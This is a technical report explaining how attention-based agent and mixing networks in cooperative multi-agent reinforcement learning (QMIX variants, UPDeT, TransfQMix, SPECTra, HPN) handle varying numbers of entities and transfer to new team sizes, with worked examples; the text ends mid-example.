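# Attention over entities in multi-agent value and mixing networks, and how well it carries over to new team sizes

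## Why standard team-learning networks are tied to one team size

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act as a team. An agent is any program that picks actions, such as the controller of one robot in a warehouse or one soldier in a video game. After each round of actions, the whole team receives a single reward, and learning adjusts the agents to increase the total reward over time. Most of the neural networks used for this have an input of fixed length, sized for a certain number of teammates and opponents. If a ninth robot joins a team of eight, the network cannot run, because the new input is longer than its input layer accepts. Around 2020, several research groups began to treat the input as a set of things in the world instead, and to summarise that set with attention, a way of taking weighted averages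 over a list of any length. Such a network can run for a team of any size, but it is harder to establish whether it also plays well at new sizes.

### The decision problem

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes it roughly as follows. The world is in some state $s$ that no agent fully observes. Each of $n$ agents receives a partial observation, and the agents simultaneously choose actions, each from its own set. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the team one reward. A single observation can miss something important, such as an enemy that stepped behind a hill a second ago, so an agent usually does better to base its choice on its whole history $\tau^a$ of observations and actions.

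Many methods for this problem learn action values. An action value $Q(\tau, u)$ estimates the total future reward from taking action $u$ now and acting well afterwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A lone agent with good action values takes the action with the highest value. The natural extension to a team is a value $Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{u})$ for every joint action, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with 12 actions each have 248,832 joint actions, and eight agents with 15 each have about 2.6 billion. Even if all these values were available, an agent that sees only part of the environment could not look up the best joint action.

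Letting each agent learn alone from the team reward avoids the explosion, but an agent is then rewarded or penalised for things its teammates did that it could not observe. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) also reports a failure in fully centralised learning, the "lazy agent" problem. Once one agent learns something useful, the other's exploration mostly lowers the team's reward, so the other learns to do nothing.

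The common compromise is to train agents centrally and have them act separately. Training usually happens in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's history. After training, each agent acts only on its own history.

### From a sum to a mixing network

Sunehag and colleagues' method, value decomposition networks or VDN, gives each agent an agent network, which turns that agent's history into a value for each of its actions. The team value is the sum of the values of the chosen actions:

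$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u}) = \sum_{a=1}^{n} Q_a(\tau^a,u^a)$$

Training compares $Q_{tot}$ with the reward received plus the best team value at the next step, and backpropagates the error through the sum into every agent network. Agents receive no individual rewards, so only the sum of the $Q_a$ has to be correct, and, as Amato points out, each $Q_a$ on its own does not predict anything in particular. Because each agent's action appears in only one term, the sum is largest when every agent maximises its own term.

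Sums can represent only a narrow class of functions, though. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B. In a sum, an agent's switch from A to B must add the same amount whatever the other agent does. Here it adds 1 if the other agent chooses A and 7 if the other agent chooses B.

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network. With $\mathbf{q} = (Q_1,\dots,Q_n)$ for the agents' chosen action values, it computes

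$$Q_{tot} = \mathrm{ELU}\big(\mathbf{q}\,|W_1(s)| + b_1(s)\big)\,|W_2(s)| + b_2(s)$$

where ELU is a fixed increasing function. The weights $W_1, W_2$ and biases $b_1, b_2$ are themselves the outputs of other networks, the hypernetworks, which take the state $s$ as input. (A hypernetwork is any network whose output is the weights of another.) The rule for combining agents can thus differ from one situation to the next. The absolute values keep the weights non-negative, so that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Feeding $s$ straight into the mixing network would have put it under the same restriction, and there is no reason why the team's value should only ever rise with, say, an enemy's health.

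This monotonic mixing is what lets each agent choose alone. In the fuller account by Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the proof replaces the agents' values by their maxima one at a time:

$$Q_{tot}\big(Q_1(u^1),Q_2(u^2),\dots,Q_n(u^n)\big) \le Q_{tot}\big(\max Q_1,Q_2(u^2),\dots,Q_n(u^n)\big)$$
$$\le \dots \le Q_{tot}\big(\max Q_1,\max Q_2,\dots,\max Q_n\big)$$

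The last expression is what the team gets when every agent takes its own best action, so no joint action does better. After training, one can discard the mixing network and its hypernetworks.

Monotonic mixing cannot represent every game exactly. If the 0 in the little game becomes a 2, an agent should play A when its partner plays A and B when its partner plays B. No monotonic mixture can represent that exactly, because an agent's best action now depends on a choice its partner makes at the same moment. Monotonic mixing still improves on a sum. Rashid and colleagues added a first move to the original game, in which one agent chooses between that game and a safe one whose payoff is always 7. VDN's best fit put the original game's top payoff at about 6.5, so it chose the safe game, while QMIX learned the correct value of 8.

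VDN has one advantage here because it sums the agents' values, and a sum can have any number of terms. QMIX combines the values more flexibly by using a mixing network, but that network has a fixed number of inputs.

### Where the number of agents gets in

The dependence is easy to see in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Rashid and colleagues built on the strategy game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one soldier, sees only units within a certain radius, and fights an army controlled by the game's scripted AI. The score is the share of battles won. Map names describe the armies, so 5m_vs_6m sets five marines against six. Suppose someone trains QMIX on that map and then tries to load the trained networks into 8m_vs_9m.

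The agent's input vector fails first when the team size changes. It holds one block of numbers for every other unit, ordered by unit ID. Moving from five agents against six enemies to eight against nine increases the number of blocks from ten (four allies and six enemies) to sixteen. The agents share one set of weights, so the input also includes an ID code to distinguish them. This code is a row of zeros with a single 1, and it grows from five digits to eight.

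The output layer also grows with the number of enemies. A SMAC agent has six actions that don't target a particular enemy (four directions, stop, and a do-nothing action for the dead) and one "attack enemy $i$" action per enemy. That makes 12 actions on the first map and 15 on the second. Across SMAC, the number of actions ranges from 7, against a single enemy, to 70, against 64. The agent's previous action is also part of its input, so a longer action list lengthens the input vector further.

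Two more mismatches occur in the components used only for training. The state vector fed to the hypernetworks has a block for every unit on the map, so it is now longer. The mixing network also receives eight action values instead of the five it expects. This is a mismatch because $W_1$ has one row per agent, so with $n$ agents and a hidden layer of width $h$, a hypernetwork has to output $n \cdot h$ numbers for that matrix alone. Both mismatches must be fixed to continue training in the new battle, but not to run the agents there.

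Reserving empty input slots for the largest number of units expected lets the network run with different team sizes, but it doesn't train the network to use those slots. If a slot holds only zeros throughout training, the weights attached to it receive no gradient and keep their random initial values. The network therefore hasn't learned how to respond when a unit later fills that slot. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how adaptable such methods are, counts fixed agent sets among the typical restrictions of centrally trained methods.

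### The same problem with entities

Describing the problem differently removes the slots. Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, motivate this description with football, which people play five-a-side and eleven-a-side. A striker who has broken through and faces only the goalkeeper is in the same situation in both games, and should be able to use in one game what they learned in the other.

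In this form the world contains a set $\mathcal{E}$ of entities. An entity is one thing in the environment, such as an agent, an opponent or a landmark, and a feature vector $s^e$ of fixed length describes it: its present condition (position, speed, health) and its type. The state is simply the set of these vectors. Some of the entities are agents, meaning that a learned policy controls them. A visibility mask $\mu(s^a, s^e)$ equals 1 if agent $a$ can see entity $e$ and 0 if it cannot, and every agent can see itself. What the agent observes is the visible part of the set:

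$$o^a = \{\, s^e : \mu(s^a,s^e) = 1,\ e \in \mathcal{E} \,\}$$

The number and types of entities may differ between episodes. During an episode, entities may drop out, as when a soldier dies, but no new ones join.

An observation or state can be written as an entity matrix with one row for each of the $k$ entities and one column for each of their $z$ features. Only the number of rows depends on the population. A conventional first layer of width $h$ takes the concatenated rows as input, so it needs about $k \cdot z \cdot h$ weights. A shared embedding applies the same $z \times h$ matrix to every row, so it needs $z \cdot h$ weights for any number of rows.

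*TransfQMix* (Gallici, Martin and Masmitja, 2023) presents a version of QMIX that uses attention in both the agents and the mixer. In Spread, one of its test games, $n$ agents on a plane have to cover $n$ landmarks without colliding. Landmarks are not assigned, so each agent must anticipate which ones the others will take. The reward falls as the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent grows, and it falls further with every collision. An agent's entity matrix in Spread has four columns and the embedding has width 32, so the embedding layer needs 128 weights whatever the team size. A layer of the same width that took the flattened matrix as input would need 768 weights with three agents and three landmarks, and 1,536 with six of each.

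The sizes of the complete networks, in thousands of parameters, show where most of the growth happens:

| Network | Spread, 3 agents | Spread, 6 agents | SMAC, 27 against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, agent | 27 | 28 | 49 |
| QMIX, mixer | 18 | 56 | 283 |
| QPLEX, mixer | 251 | 597 | 3,184 |
| TransfQMix, agent | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| TransfQMix, mixer | 50 | 50 | 50 |

QMIX's agent network is almost the same size in both Spread games, but its mixer, including the hypernetworks, triples in size from three agents to six. The state in Spread joins all the agents' observations, and each observation gets longer as the team grows, so the hypernetworks' input grows roughly with the square of the team size. QMIX still has fewer parameters overall than TransfQMix in both games (45,000 against 100,000 with three agents, and 84,000 against 100,000 with six), so the table does not show that TransfQMix saves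 memory for small teams. TransfQMix's parameter counts stay the same as the team grows, which is what matters for transfer. Using attention somewhere in a network does not by itself make the network independent of team size. QPLEX, a more expressive successor to QMIX, already uses attention in part of its mixer, yet its mixer is the largest of the three on every map.

### Order and number

Treating entities as a set also changes how a network responds when their order changes. A function is permutation invariant if reordering its inputs leaves the output unchanged, and permutation equivariant if reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. The lists (1, 4, 7) and (7, 1, 4) both sum to 12, so summing is invariant. Subtracting the mean from each entry turns (1, 4, 7) into (−3, 0, 3) and (7, 1, 4) into (3, −3, 0). The outputs move with the inputs, so this operation is equivariant.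 An ordinary layer with weights 1, 2 and 3 gives 30 for the first list and 21 for the second, and is neither.

An agent in SMAC needs both properties. If two enemies swap places in the list, the value of "move north" should stay the same, and the values of "attack enemy 1" and "attack enemy 2" should swap. The idea predates the entity form. Sunehag and colleagues called a joint policy $\pi$ "agent invariant" when $\pi(p(\bar{h})) = p(\pi(\bar{h}))$ for every reordering $p$ of the agents' histories $\bar{h}$, which this report calls equivariance. They also noted that this property is not always desirable, since some teams need specialists, and in those cases they gave each agent a role label.

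A network can ignore the order of its inputs and still require a fixed number of them. For example, a network that sorts three numbers and feeds them to an ordinary layer gives the same output whatever order they arrive in, but it accepts only three numbers.

### What counts as carrying over

A network that can run at a new team size can be tested there in several ways. Hu and colleagues complain that claims of "generalization" often leave unclear whether a network succeeded immediately, after further training, or after training from scratch. Zero-shot transfer means running the trained network at the new size with no further training. Fine-tuning means continuing to train it at that size, and the natural comparison is with a network trained from scratch at that size.

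Whether the new size falls inside or outside the trained range also matters. If a network trains on teams of 3, 4 and 6 agents, five is a held-out size (one not used in training) inside that range, and eight is outside it. Success at five is some evidence that the network has learned a rule that varies smoothly with the number of agents. It is much weaker evidence that the network will succeed at eight, where agents may be more crowded than in any training case.

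Scores at different team sizes are also hard to compare. The range of rewards in Spread changes with $n$, so Gallici and colleagues report the percentage of landmarks that have an agent nearby at the end. Larger tasks aren't always harder, either. They treat 5m_vs_6m as harder than 8m_vs_9m, which makes sense because one extra enemy is a bigger advantage against five soldiers than against eight. A lower score at a new size might therefore mean that the policy carries over badly, or only that the new task is harder. The fairest comparison is with a network of the same design trained at the new size.

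Another weakness of SMAC is that the armies and starting positions on each map never change, so a memorised sequence of moves can be enough to do well. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could observe only their own ID and the number of steps since the battle began. These blind agents failed to learn a good policy on only four of the SMAC maps, including 5m_vs_6m. A high win rate on the training map is therefore poor evidence that agents respond to the entities they observe. SMACv2, the proposed replacement, draws unit types and starting positions at random for every battle, and the blind agents could not learn a good policy on any of its maps.

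SMACv2, however, does not test new team sizes by itself. Each scenario fixes the armies at 5, 10 or 20 a side, or at 10 against 11 or 20 against 23, and draws unit types with the same probabilities in training and testing. To test a new size, an experimenter has to train on one scenario and test on another. The equal-sided scenarios suit this fairly well, because Ellis and colleagues saw no real change in difficulty as the number of agents rose. Win rates in the unequal scenarios were very low, especially at 20 against 23, so a poor result there after a change of size would be hard to interpret.

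## How attention turns a varying list of entities into action values

The agent network has to turn an entity matrix with any number of rows into one value for each action. Five marines against six enemies make 11 rows, and eight against nine make 17, so the network needs a step that accepts either number with the same parameters. That step is usually attention, which takes a weighted average of the rows and computes the averaging weights from the rows themselves, so its parameters don't have to be sized for a particular team.

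### From rows to a weighted average

Iqbal and colleagues describe the steps for attention QMIX, their version of QMIX that replaces its fixed-size layers with attention layers. Most later designs share these steps but differ in how they use the result.

*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) represents each entity in a StarCraft battle as a matrix row containing its visibility, distance from the observing agent, relative horizontal and vertical position, health, shield and unit type. With $k$ entities and $z$ features, the shared embedding turns this $k \times z$ matrix into a $k \times h$ matrix $X$ of embeddings.

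Three more learned matrices, $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$, turn embeddings into queries, keys and values. (The last name is unlucky, since these values are vectors of content and have nothing to do with action values.) In the simplest case only the agent's own row $x_a$ produces a query, while every row produces a key and a value:

$$q = x_a W^Q, \qquad K = XW^K, \qquad V = XW^V$$

Each entity's score is the dot product of the query and that entity's key, divided by $\sqrt{h}$. The division reduces the scores, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores would push nearly all the weight onto a single entity.

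An agent may only use what it can see, and this is where the visibility mask comes in. The network replaces the score of every hidden entity with minus infinity. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$s_e = \begin{cases} q \cdot k_e / \sqrt{h} & \text{if } \mu(s^a,s^e)=1 \\ -\infty & \text{if } \mu(s^a,s^e)=0 \end{cases} \qquad \alpha_e = \frac{\exp(s_e)}{\sum_{e'} \exp(s_{e'})} \qquad o = \sum_e \alpha_e v_e$$

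Since $\exp(-\infty)$ is zero, setting a hidden entity's score to $-\infty$ before the softmax gives it a weight of exactly zero, and the weights of the visible entities sum to one. If the network instead set the hidden weights to zero after the softmax, the scores of hidden entities would still be in the denominator and would shrink the visible weights by an amount that depends on things the agent cannot see.

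A single set of weights can rank the entities in only one way, so most networks run several attention heads in parallel. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, and the network concatenates the heads' outputs. Attention QMIX has four heads.

The table follows one head through the two battles, with an embedding width of 32.

| Quantity | Shape | 11 entities | 17 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
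| Entity matrix | $k \times z$ | $11 \times z$ | $17 \times z$ |
| Embedding matrix (learned) | $z \times h$ | $z \times 32$ | $z \times 32$ |
| Embeddings $X$ | $k \times h$ | $11 \times 32$ | $17 \times 32$ |
| $W^Q$, $W^K$, $W^V$ (learned) | $h \times h$ | $32 \times 32$ | $32 \times 32$ |
| Query | $1 \times h$ | $1 \times 32$ | $1 \times 32$ |
| Keys, values | $k \times h$ | $11 \times 32$ | $17 \times 32$ |
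| Scores, mask, weights $\alpha$ | $1 \times k$ | $1 \times 11$ | $1 \times 17$ |
| Output $o$ | $1 \times h$ | $1 \times 32$ | $1 \times 32$ |

The number of entities appears only in quantities that the network recomputes at every time step. The learned matrices and the output have the same shape in both battles. Gallici and colleagues' formula for TransfQMix looks like an exception because it divides the scores by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of rows, while the other papers use the width of the keys in place of $n$. The $n$ may be a misprint. Taken literally, the formula would not change the learned weights, but it would bring the scores closer together as the team grew.

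### The same weights with three entities and with five

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ are all the identity matrix, so the queries, keys and values equal the embeddings. The agent's own embedding is (1, 0), so its score for each entity is the first coordinate of that entity's embedding divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The agent first faces enemies A and B, and later C and D join them. The last column repeats the five-entity case when the agent cannot see C.

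| Entity | Embedding | Score | Weight, 3 entities | Weight, 5 entities | Weight, C hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Enemy A | (2, 1) | 1.41 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Enemy B | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Enemy C | (2, 0) | 1.41 | – | 0.35 | 0 |
| Enemy D | (−1, 1) | −0.71 | – | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Output | | | (1.44, 0.86) | (1.53, 0.56) | (1.28, 0.87) |

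The output always has two coordinates, so the next layer can stay the same. But enemy A's weight falls from 0.58 to 0.35 when the new entities join, even though A hasn't changed, because the weights always sum to 1 and C has the same score as A. *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams* (2020), in which each agent averages over its opponents in this way, points out that the total attention an agent gives them is therefore fixed. Duplicating every entity would also leave the output unchanged, which affects what such a network can count.

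Masking C also differs from filling its row with zeros, as standard networks do in their padded vectors. A row of zeros has a score of 0, and $\exp(0)$ is 1, so the empty row would take 12% of the total weight and contribute nothing. The output would shrink from (1.28, 0.87) to (1.13, 0.77). Many empty rows would shrink it severely.

The extra matrices let a second head score the entities differently. If its $W^Q$ turned the agent's query into (0, 1), its scores would depend on the second coordinate instead of the first. With three entities, that head would put 0.58 of its weight on B and output (0.71, 1.44). The next layer would receive both heads' outputs, four numbers in total.

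### Telling entities apart without positions

In a conventional input vector, the position of a block shows which unit it describes, and the first layer learns separate weights for each block. A shared embedding uses the same weights for every unit, so position no longer identifies the unit.

Gallici and colleagues make up for the loss with two extra features per row. IS_SELF is 1 in the observing agent's own row and 0 elsewhere. IS_AGENT is 1 for every member of the team, including the observer, and 0 for everything else. In Spread, where agents have to cover landmarks without colliding, each row holds a relative position and these two flags. The agent's own row is (0, 0, 1, 1), a teammate's is $(x, y, 0, 1)$ and a landmark's is $(x, y, 0, 0)$. Without IS_AGENT, a teammate and a landmark in the same spot would have identical rows, though the agent should steer towards the landmark and away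 from the teammate.

In the embedding layer, a flag adds a fixed vector to the rows that carry it. Learning a separate embedding matrix for each kind of entity is more flexible. *SPECTra* (Park, Seong and Ko, 2025) uses one matrix for the agent itself, one for allies and one for enemies, so a low health reading can mean something different in each case. With either method, the number of weights depends on the number of kinds and features but not on the number of entities. However, the length of SMAC's unit-type code depends on how many types the map contains, so TransfQMix can move between two maps only if their features match.

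IS_SELF also replaces the one-hot agent ID used in standard networks, but it carries less information. It marks the observer in the same way for every agent, so two agents with identical histories must compute identical action values, whereas an ID would let them differ. TransfQMix also drops some other SMAC inputs, including the agent's previous action and the edges of the map, because not every entity has them.

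Adding a position code to each entity, as language models do with words to represent their order, would make the outputs depend on the order of the list, which the design is meant to avoid. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that if an identity or position code belongs to a slot in the list, moving an agent to another slot changes its embedding, so reordering the agents no longer just reorders the outputs in the same way.

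Attention QMIX does not need an IS_SELF flag, because the choice of query row determines which agent's point of view the output represents. All its agents share one entity matrix, so no row could be "self" for every agent.

### What the network reads out

The designer must choose a read-out, the vector or vectors from attention that are used to compute action values. Attention QMIX passes the output for the agent's own row to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a layer that carries a memory vector from one time step to the next. SPECTra does almost the same and calls it single-agent query attention. It adds the agent's own embedding to the attention output before the GRU, so the agent's own features reach the GRU even when attention gives more weight to other entities.

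The main alternative is self-attention, in which every row produces a query and the layer returns a new vector for every row. With only one layer, the agent's own row gets the same output as if it were the only query, because a row's output doesn't depend on the other rows' queries. The extra computation is useful when the network also uses the other rows' outputs, or when it has a second attention layer. In the second layer, the agent's row can draw on an enemy's row that already reflects how close that enemy is to an ally.

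*UPDeT* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses an agent network built on a transformer, an architecture that stacks self-attention layers, in this case two. The input has one row for each embedded entity and one for the agent's memory, which makes seven rows in a battle of three marines against three. After the last layer, the agent's own row yields the values of the six non-attack actions, and each enemy's row yields the value of attacking that enemy. UPDeT discards the two allies' output rows because no action corresponds to them. Attention should already have passed any relevant information about the allies to the other rows. The memory row is carried forward to the next time step.

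TransfQMix also adds a memory row, filled with zeros at the start of an episode, but it reads the ordinary action values from that row. Gallici and colleagues compare it to the extra first token that the language model BERT uses to represent a whole sentence. A single vector of 32 numbers therefore has to both summarize the present situation and carry information forward. Hu, Zhu and colleagues also tried giving every entity its own memory. That stores more detail, but the memory grows with the number of entities, and the network has to track which row belongs to which entity from one step to the next.

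Attention QMIX cannot stack layers in this way because its agents share an entity matrix. Suppose agent 1 sees agent 2, and agent 2 sees an enemy that a hill hides from agent 1. After one layer, agent 2's row contains information about the enemy. If agent 1 could attend to that row in a second layer, it would receive this information even though its mask correctly hides the enemy in both layers. This would cause no visible problem in training, since the simulator has all the data. But when acting on its own, agent 1 could not compute agent 2's row because it would lack the enemy's features. Iqbal and colleagues therefore allow only one attention layer in the agent network. Layers that process each row separately are still safe, since they move no information between rows.

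UPDeT and TransfQMix build a separate entity matrix for each agent from that agent's own observation, so hidden information can't leak in however many layers they stack. This requires more computation during training, because each agent needs its own full set of rows instead of the team sharing one set.

A network can also run self-attention and then reduce the output rows to one vector by a fixed rule, such as taking the mean or maximum of each coordinate. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents. They played in a simulated world with up to three hiders, three seekers, nine boxes and two ramps. The network joined the agent's own features to each object's features and embedded the result with weights shared by all objects of the same type. It then applied one self-attention layer,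 averaged the rows, joined the average to the agent's own features again and passed the result to a recurrent layer. Without this second joining, the agent's own features would be just one contribution among many, because an average treats all rows equally.

Another way to get a fixed number of vectors is to learn the queries directly. The network stores, say, four query vectors as weights instead of computing a query from an entity's row. Each query produces its own weighted average, and the four results together have a fixed length. This method comes from the Set Transformer, a 2019 architecture for sets. None of the agent networks described here uses it, though Park and colleagues use the idea in part of their mixing network. Its drawback for an agent network is that the stored queries are the same whichever agent is observing, so the agent's own situation has to enter in some other way,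 for instance through an IS_SELF flag.

The last option does without attention and simply adds up separately embedded rows. Hao, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multiagent Reinforcement Learning via Permutation Invariant and Permutation Equivariant Networks*, do this in their Hyper Policy Network, or HPN. They argue that one embedding matrix for all entities is too restrictive, so they let a hypernetwork generate a matrix for each entity from that entity's own features $x_j$:

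$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{k} x_j\, W_{in}(x_j)$$

An enemy with little health left therefore gets a different matrix from one at full health. All entities share the same hypernetwork, so $x_j W_{in}(x_j)$ is still one function applied to every row, though a more flexible one than a single matrix can provide. Ordinary layers then turn the sum $z$ into a memory and into values for the ordinary actions. HPN computes each entity's vector separately, so enemy A contributes the same vector to the sum whether or not enemy B is standing next to it. Only the layers after the sum can take the combination into account.

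In the example, going from three entities to five changes the results of two of the fixed rules: the sum goes from (3, 3) to (4, 4) and the mean from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.8), while the maximum stays at (2, 2). The sum can therefore leave the range seen in training as entities are added, while the mean and the maximum stay within the range of the individual embeddings.

Park and colleagues classify HPN as tied to a fixed number of agents, which is puzzling because nothing in the equation has a size that depends on $k$. The dependence may come from other inputs, such as an ID code. In the version of HPN that uses QMIX, it certainly comes from the standard mixing network.

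### Actions aimed at an entity

A fixed-size read-out can produce the values for moving and stopping, but attacks are harder because their number changes with the number of enemies. Attention QMIX gives each enemy a numbered tag at the start of the episode and reserves one attack action per tag, up to a fixed maximum. The network can therefore take in any number of entities, but it can't output values for more attacks than that maximum. Because attention ignores the order of the rows, the network can match "attack tag 3" to the right enemy only if that enemy's features include its tag.

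Pairing actions with entities lets the number of action values vary. The network computes the value of an action aimed at an entity from that entity's embedding, using the same weights for every entity, so it outputs nine attack values when there are nine enemies. Hu, Zhu and colleagues introduced this in UPDeT as policy decoupling.

Hao and colleagues prove that if the read-out stays the same when two enemies swap places in the list, the output layer must receive the entities' features a second time, in their current order. Anything computed from the read-out alone would also stay the same after the swap, but the attack values should swap with the enemies.

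The designs differ in how they bring them back:

$$Q(\text{attack } e) = \tilde{x}_e\, \hat{w} \quad \text{(TransfQMix)}$$
$$Q(\text{attack } e) = \frac{q_{act} \cdot k_e}{\sqrt{d}} \quad \text{(SPECTra, one head)}$$
$$Q(\text{attack } e) = m\, W_{out}(x_e) \quad \text{(HPN)}$$

In TransfQMix, $\tilde{x}_e$ is the enemy's row after the self-attention layers and $\hat{w}$ is a learned column of $h$ weights. UPDeT works the same way. SPECTra computes a second query $q_{act}$ from the agent's memory, takes its dot product with each entity's key $k_e$, and averages the results over the heads, each of width $d$. In HPN, a second hypernetwork generates the output weights for each enemy from that enemy's features and applies them to the agent's memory $m$.

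A simplified version of SPECTra's method computes the value of each attack in the worked example as the dot product of the attention output and that enemy's embedding, leaving out the scaling and the learned matrices. With three entities, the values are 3.7 for attacking A and 1.7 for attacking B. With five, they are 3.6, 1.1, 3.1 and −1.0 for attacking A, B, C and D. The agent attacks A in both cases, and the two new actions need no additional weights.

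Park and colleagues object to reading an attack value from the enemy's row, as UPDeT does. The value of an attack depends mainly on the relation between the attacker and its target, so the enemy's row should give the attacker a high weight. In one game state, UPDeT's row for a badly wounded enemy gave more weight to an ally than to that enemy, and the agent moved instead of attacking. This example illustrates the problem but doesn't show that it is common, because it comes from a single game and both networks in the comparison were trained without attention masks. The problem is also less severe because an enemy's row in UPDeT already contains its distance from the observing agent.

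Pairing an action with an entity works only where the action has a definite target. In Spread, agents can only move. Hide-and-seek has a grab action, but it always grabs the closest object, so one yes-or-no output is enough. Park and colleagues left entity pairing out for Google Research Football, a simulated football game with a fixed list of actions. Healing does have a definite target, and Gallici and colleagues pair it with the ally to be healed.

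The large game-playing systems of 2019 also had to choose targets. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 against professional teams, used fixed slots. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an input with room for 189 units in set categories, such as 30 creeps (minor soldiers) for each side. The system filled unused slots with zeros and, if a category overflowed, kept the units closest to its own heroes. It chose its target from the same 189 slots. Fixed slots were reasonable because the game is always five heroes against five. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played full games of StarCraft II, ran a transformer over its list of units and chose targets by matching a query against their embeddings. *TacticCraft* (2025) describes a similar target selector in a newer StarCraft II agent, which compares an embedding of the chosen action with the embedding of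 every unit.

### What the read-outs cost to compute

Using the agent's own row as the only query requires one score per entity, while self-attention requires one for every pair. In SMAC's battle of 27 marines against 30, that means 57 scores instead of 3,249 for each head and layer. Park and colleagues give the complexity as $O(nd)$ for the single query and $O(n^2d)$ for self-attention, where $n$ is the number of entities and $d$ is the width of the vectors.

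Those formulas leave out the work of computing the queries, keys and values in the first place, which grows with $nd^2$ in both designs. For small teams, this is most of the work. The following table counts the multiplications in a single attention layer of width 32 for one agent, from the embeddings to the weighted averages:

| Entities | Own row as only query | Full self-attention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
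| 20 | 43,264 | 87,040 | 2.0 |
| 57 | 121,408 | 383,040 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 423,424 | 3,174,400 | 7.5 |

In a battle of ten against ten, self-attention takes about twice as much computation per layer. The gap widens with more entities and more layers. HPN computes no attention scores, so its computation grows linearly with the number of entities, but its hypernetwork has to generate a $z \times h$ matrix for each one.

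More computation per step can still be worthwhile if the agents need fewer episodes to learn. In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues found that training with self-attention took fewer episodes than with embedding and pooling alone, but slightly more wall-clock time.

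## How the mixing network is built for a team of any size

An agent network that accepts any number of entities lets a team of any size act, but QMIX's mixing network still ties training to one team size. Several groups have rebuilt the mixing network to accept any number of agents. Their designs differ in where the weights come from and in how the team value changes when more agents join.

### What changes with the number of agents

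With $n$ agents and a hidden layer of width $h$, the mixer needs an $n \times h$ weight matrix $W_1$, a bias vector $b_1$ and a weight vector $w_2$, both of width $h$, and a scalar $b_2$. Gallici and colleagues count these as $n + 2$ vectors of width $h$ plus a scalar. With $h = 32$, the mixer has 225 parameters for five agents and 321 for eight, because $W_1$ has three more rows.

QMIX's hypernetworks have a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so a replacement has to accept a state with any number of entities and return one row of weights per agent. If two agents swap places in the list, their rows must swap too, or each agent's value would be multiplied by the other's weights. QMIX's hypernetwork does not do this because it learns separate output weights for each position in the list.

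### Agents as queries

An attention layer returns one output row per query. In attention QMIX, Iqbal and colleagues take keys and values from every entity on the map but queries only from the agents, so the layer returns five rows for five marines fighting six enemies and eight rows for eight marines fighting nine. The layer has no visibility mask, because the mixer runs only during training.

Attention QMIX has four such hypernetworks, one for each parameter of the mixer, and each returns an $n \times h$ matrix $H$. The first matrix serves as $W_1$ directly. The other parameters must not change shape with the team, so the mixer averages over the agents:

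$$W_1 = H^{(1)}, \qquad b_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_a H^{(2)}_a, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_a H^{(3)}_a, \qquad b_2 = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{a,j} H^{(4)}_{aj}$$

To keep the weights non-negative, Iqbal and colleagues replace QMIX's absolute values with a softmax across the hidden units, which they found more stable. The softmax also makes each agent's row of $W_1$ sum to 1, and does the same for $w_2$. Since the slope of the ELU function between the two layers is never above 1, raising an agent's value by 1 raises the team value by at most 1, whereas in VDN, which sums the agents' values, it raises the team value by exactly 1.

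The same hypernetwork can handle more than one value per agent. For part of their training objective, Iqbal and colleagues split the entities into two random groups and compute two values for each agent, one from its own group and one from the other. They run the first hypernetwork twice with different masks to get $2n$ rows.

### Two agents, then three

To see what the averaging does, suppose the hidden layer has two units and the four hypernetworks return the rows below. The softmax has already been applied to the rows for $W_1$ and $w_2$.

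| Agent | Action value | Row of $W_1$ | Row for $b_1$ | Row for $w_2$ | Row for $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.2, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | 3 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) |

With only agents 1 and 2, the averages are $b_1 = (0.3, 0.1)$, $w_2 = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $b_2 = 0.5$. The first layer gives

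$$4 \cdot (0.75, 0.25) + 2 \cdot (0.5, 0.5) + (0.3, 0.1) = (4.3, 2.1)$$

ELU leaves positive numbers as they are, so the team value is $0.5 \cdot 4.3 + 0.5 \cdot 2.1 + 0.5 = 3.7$.

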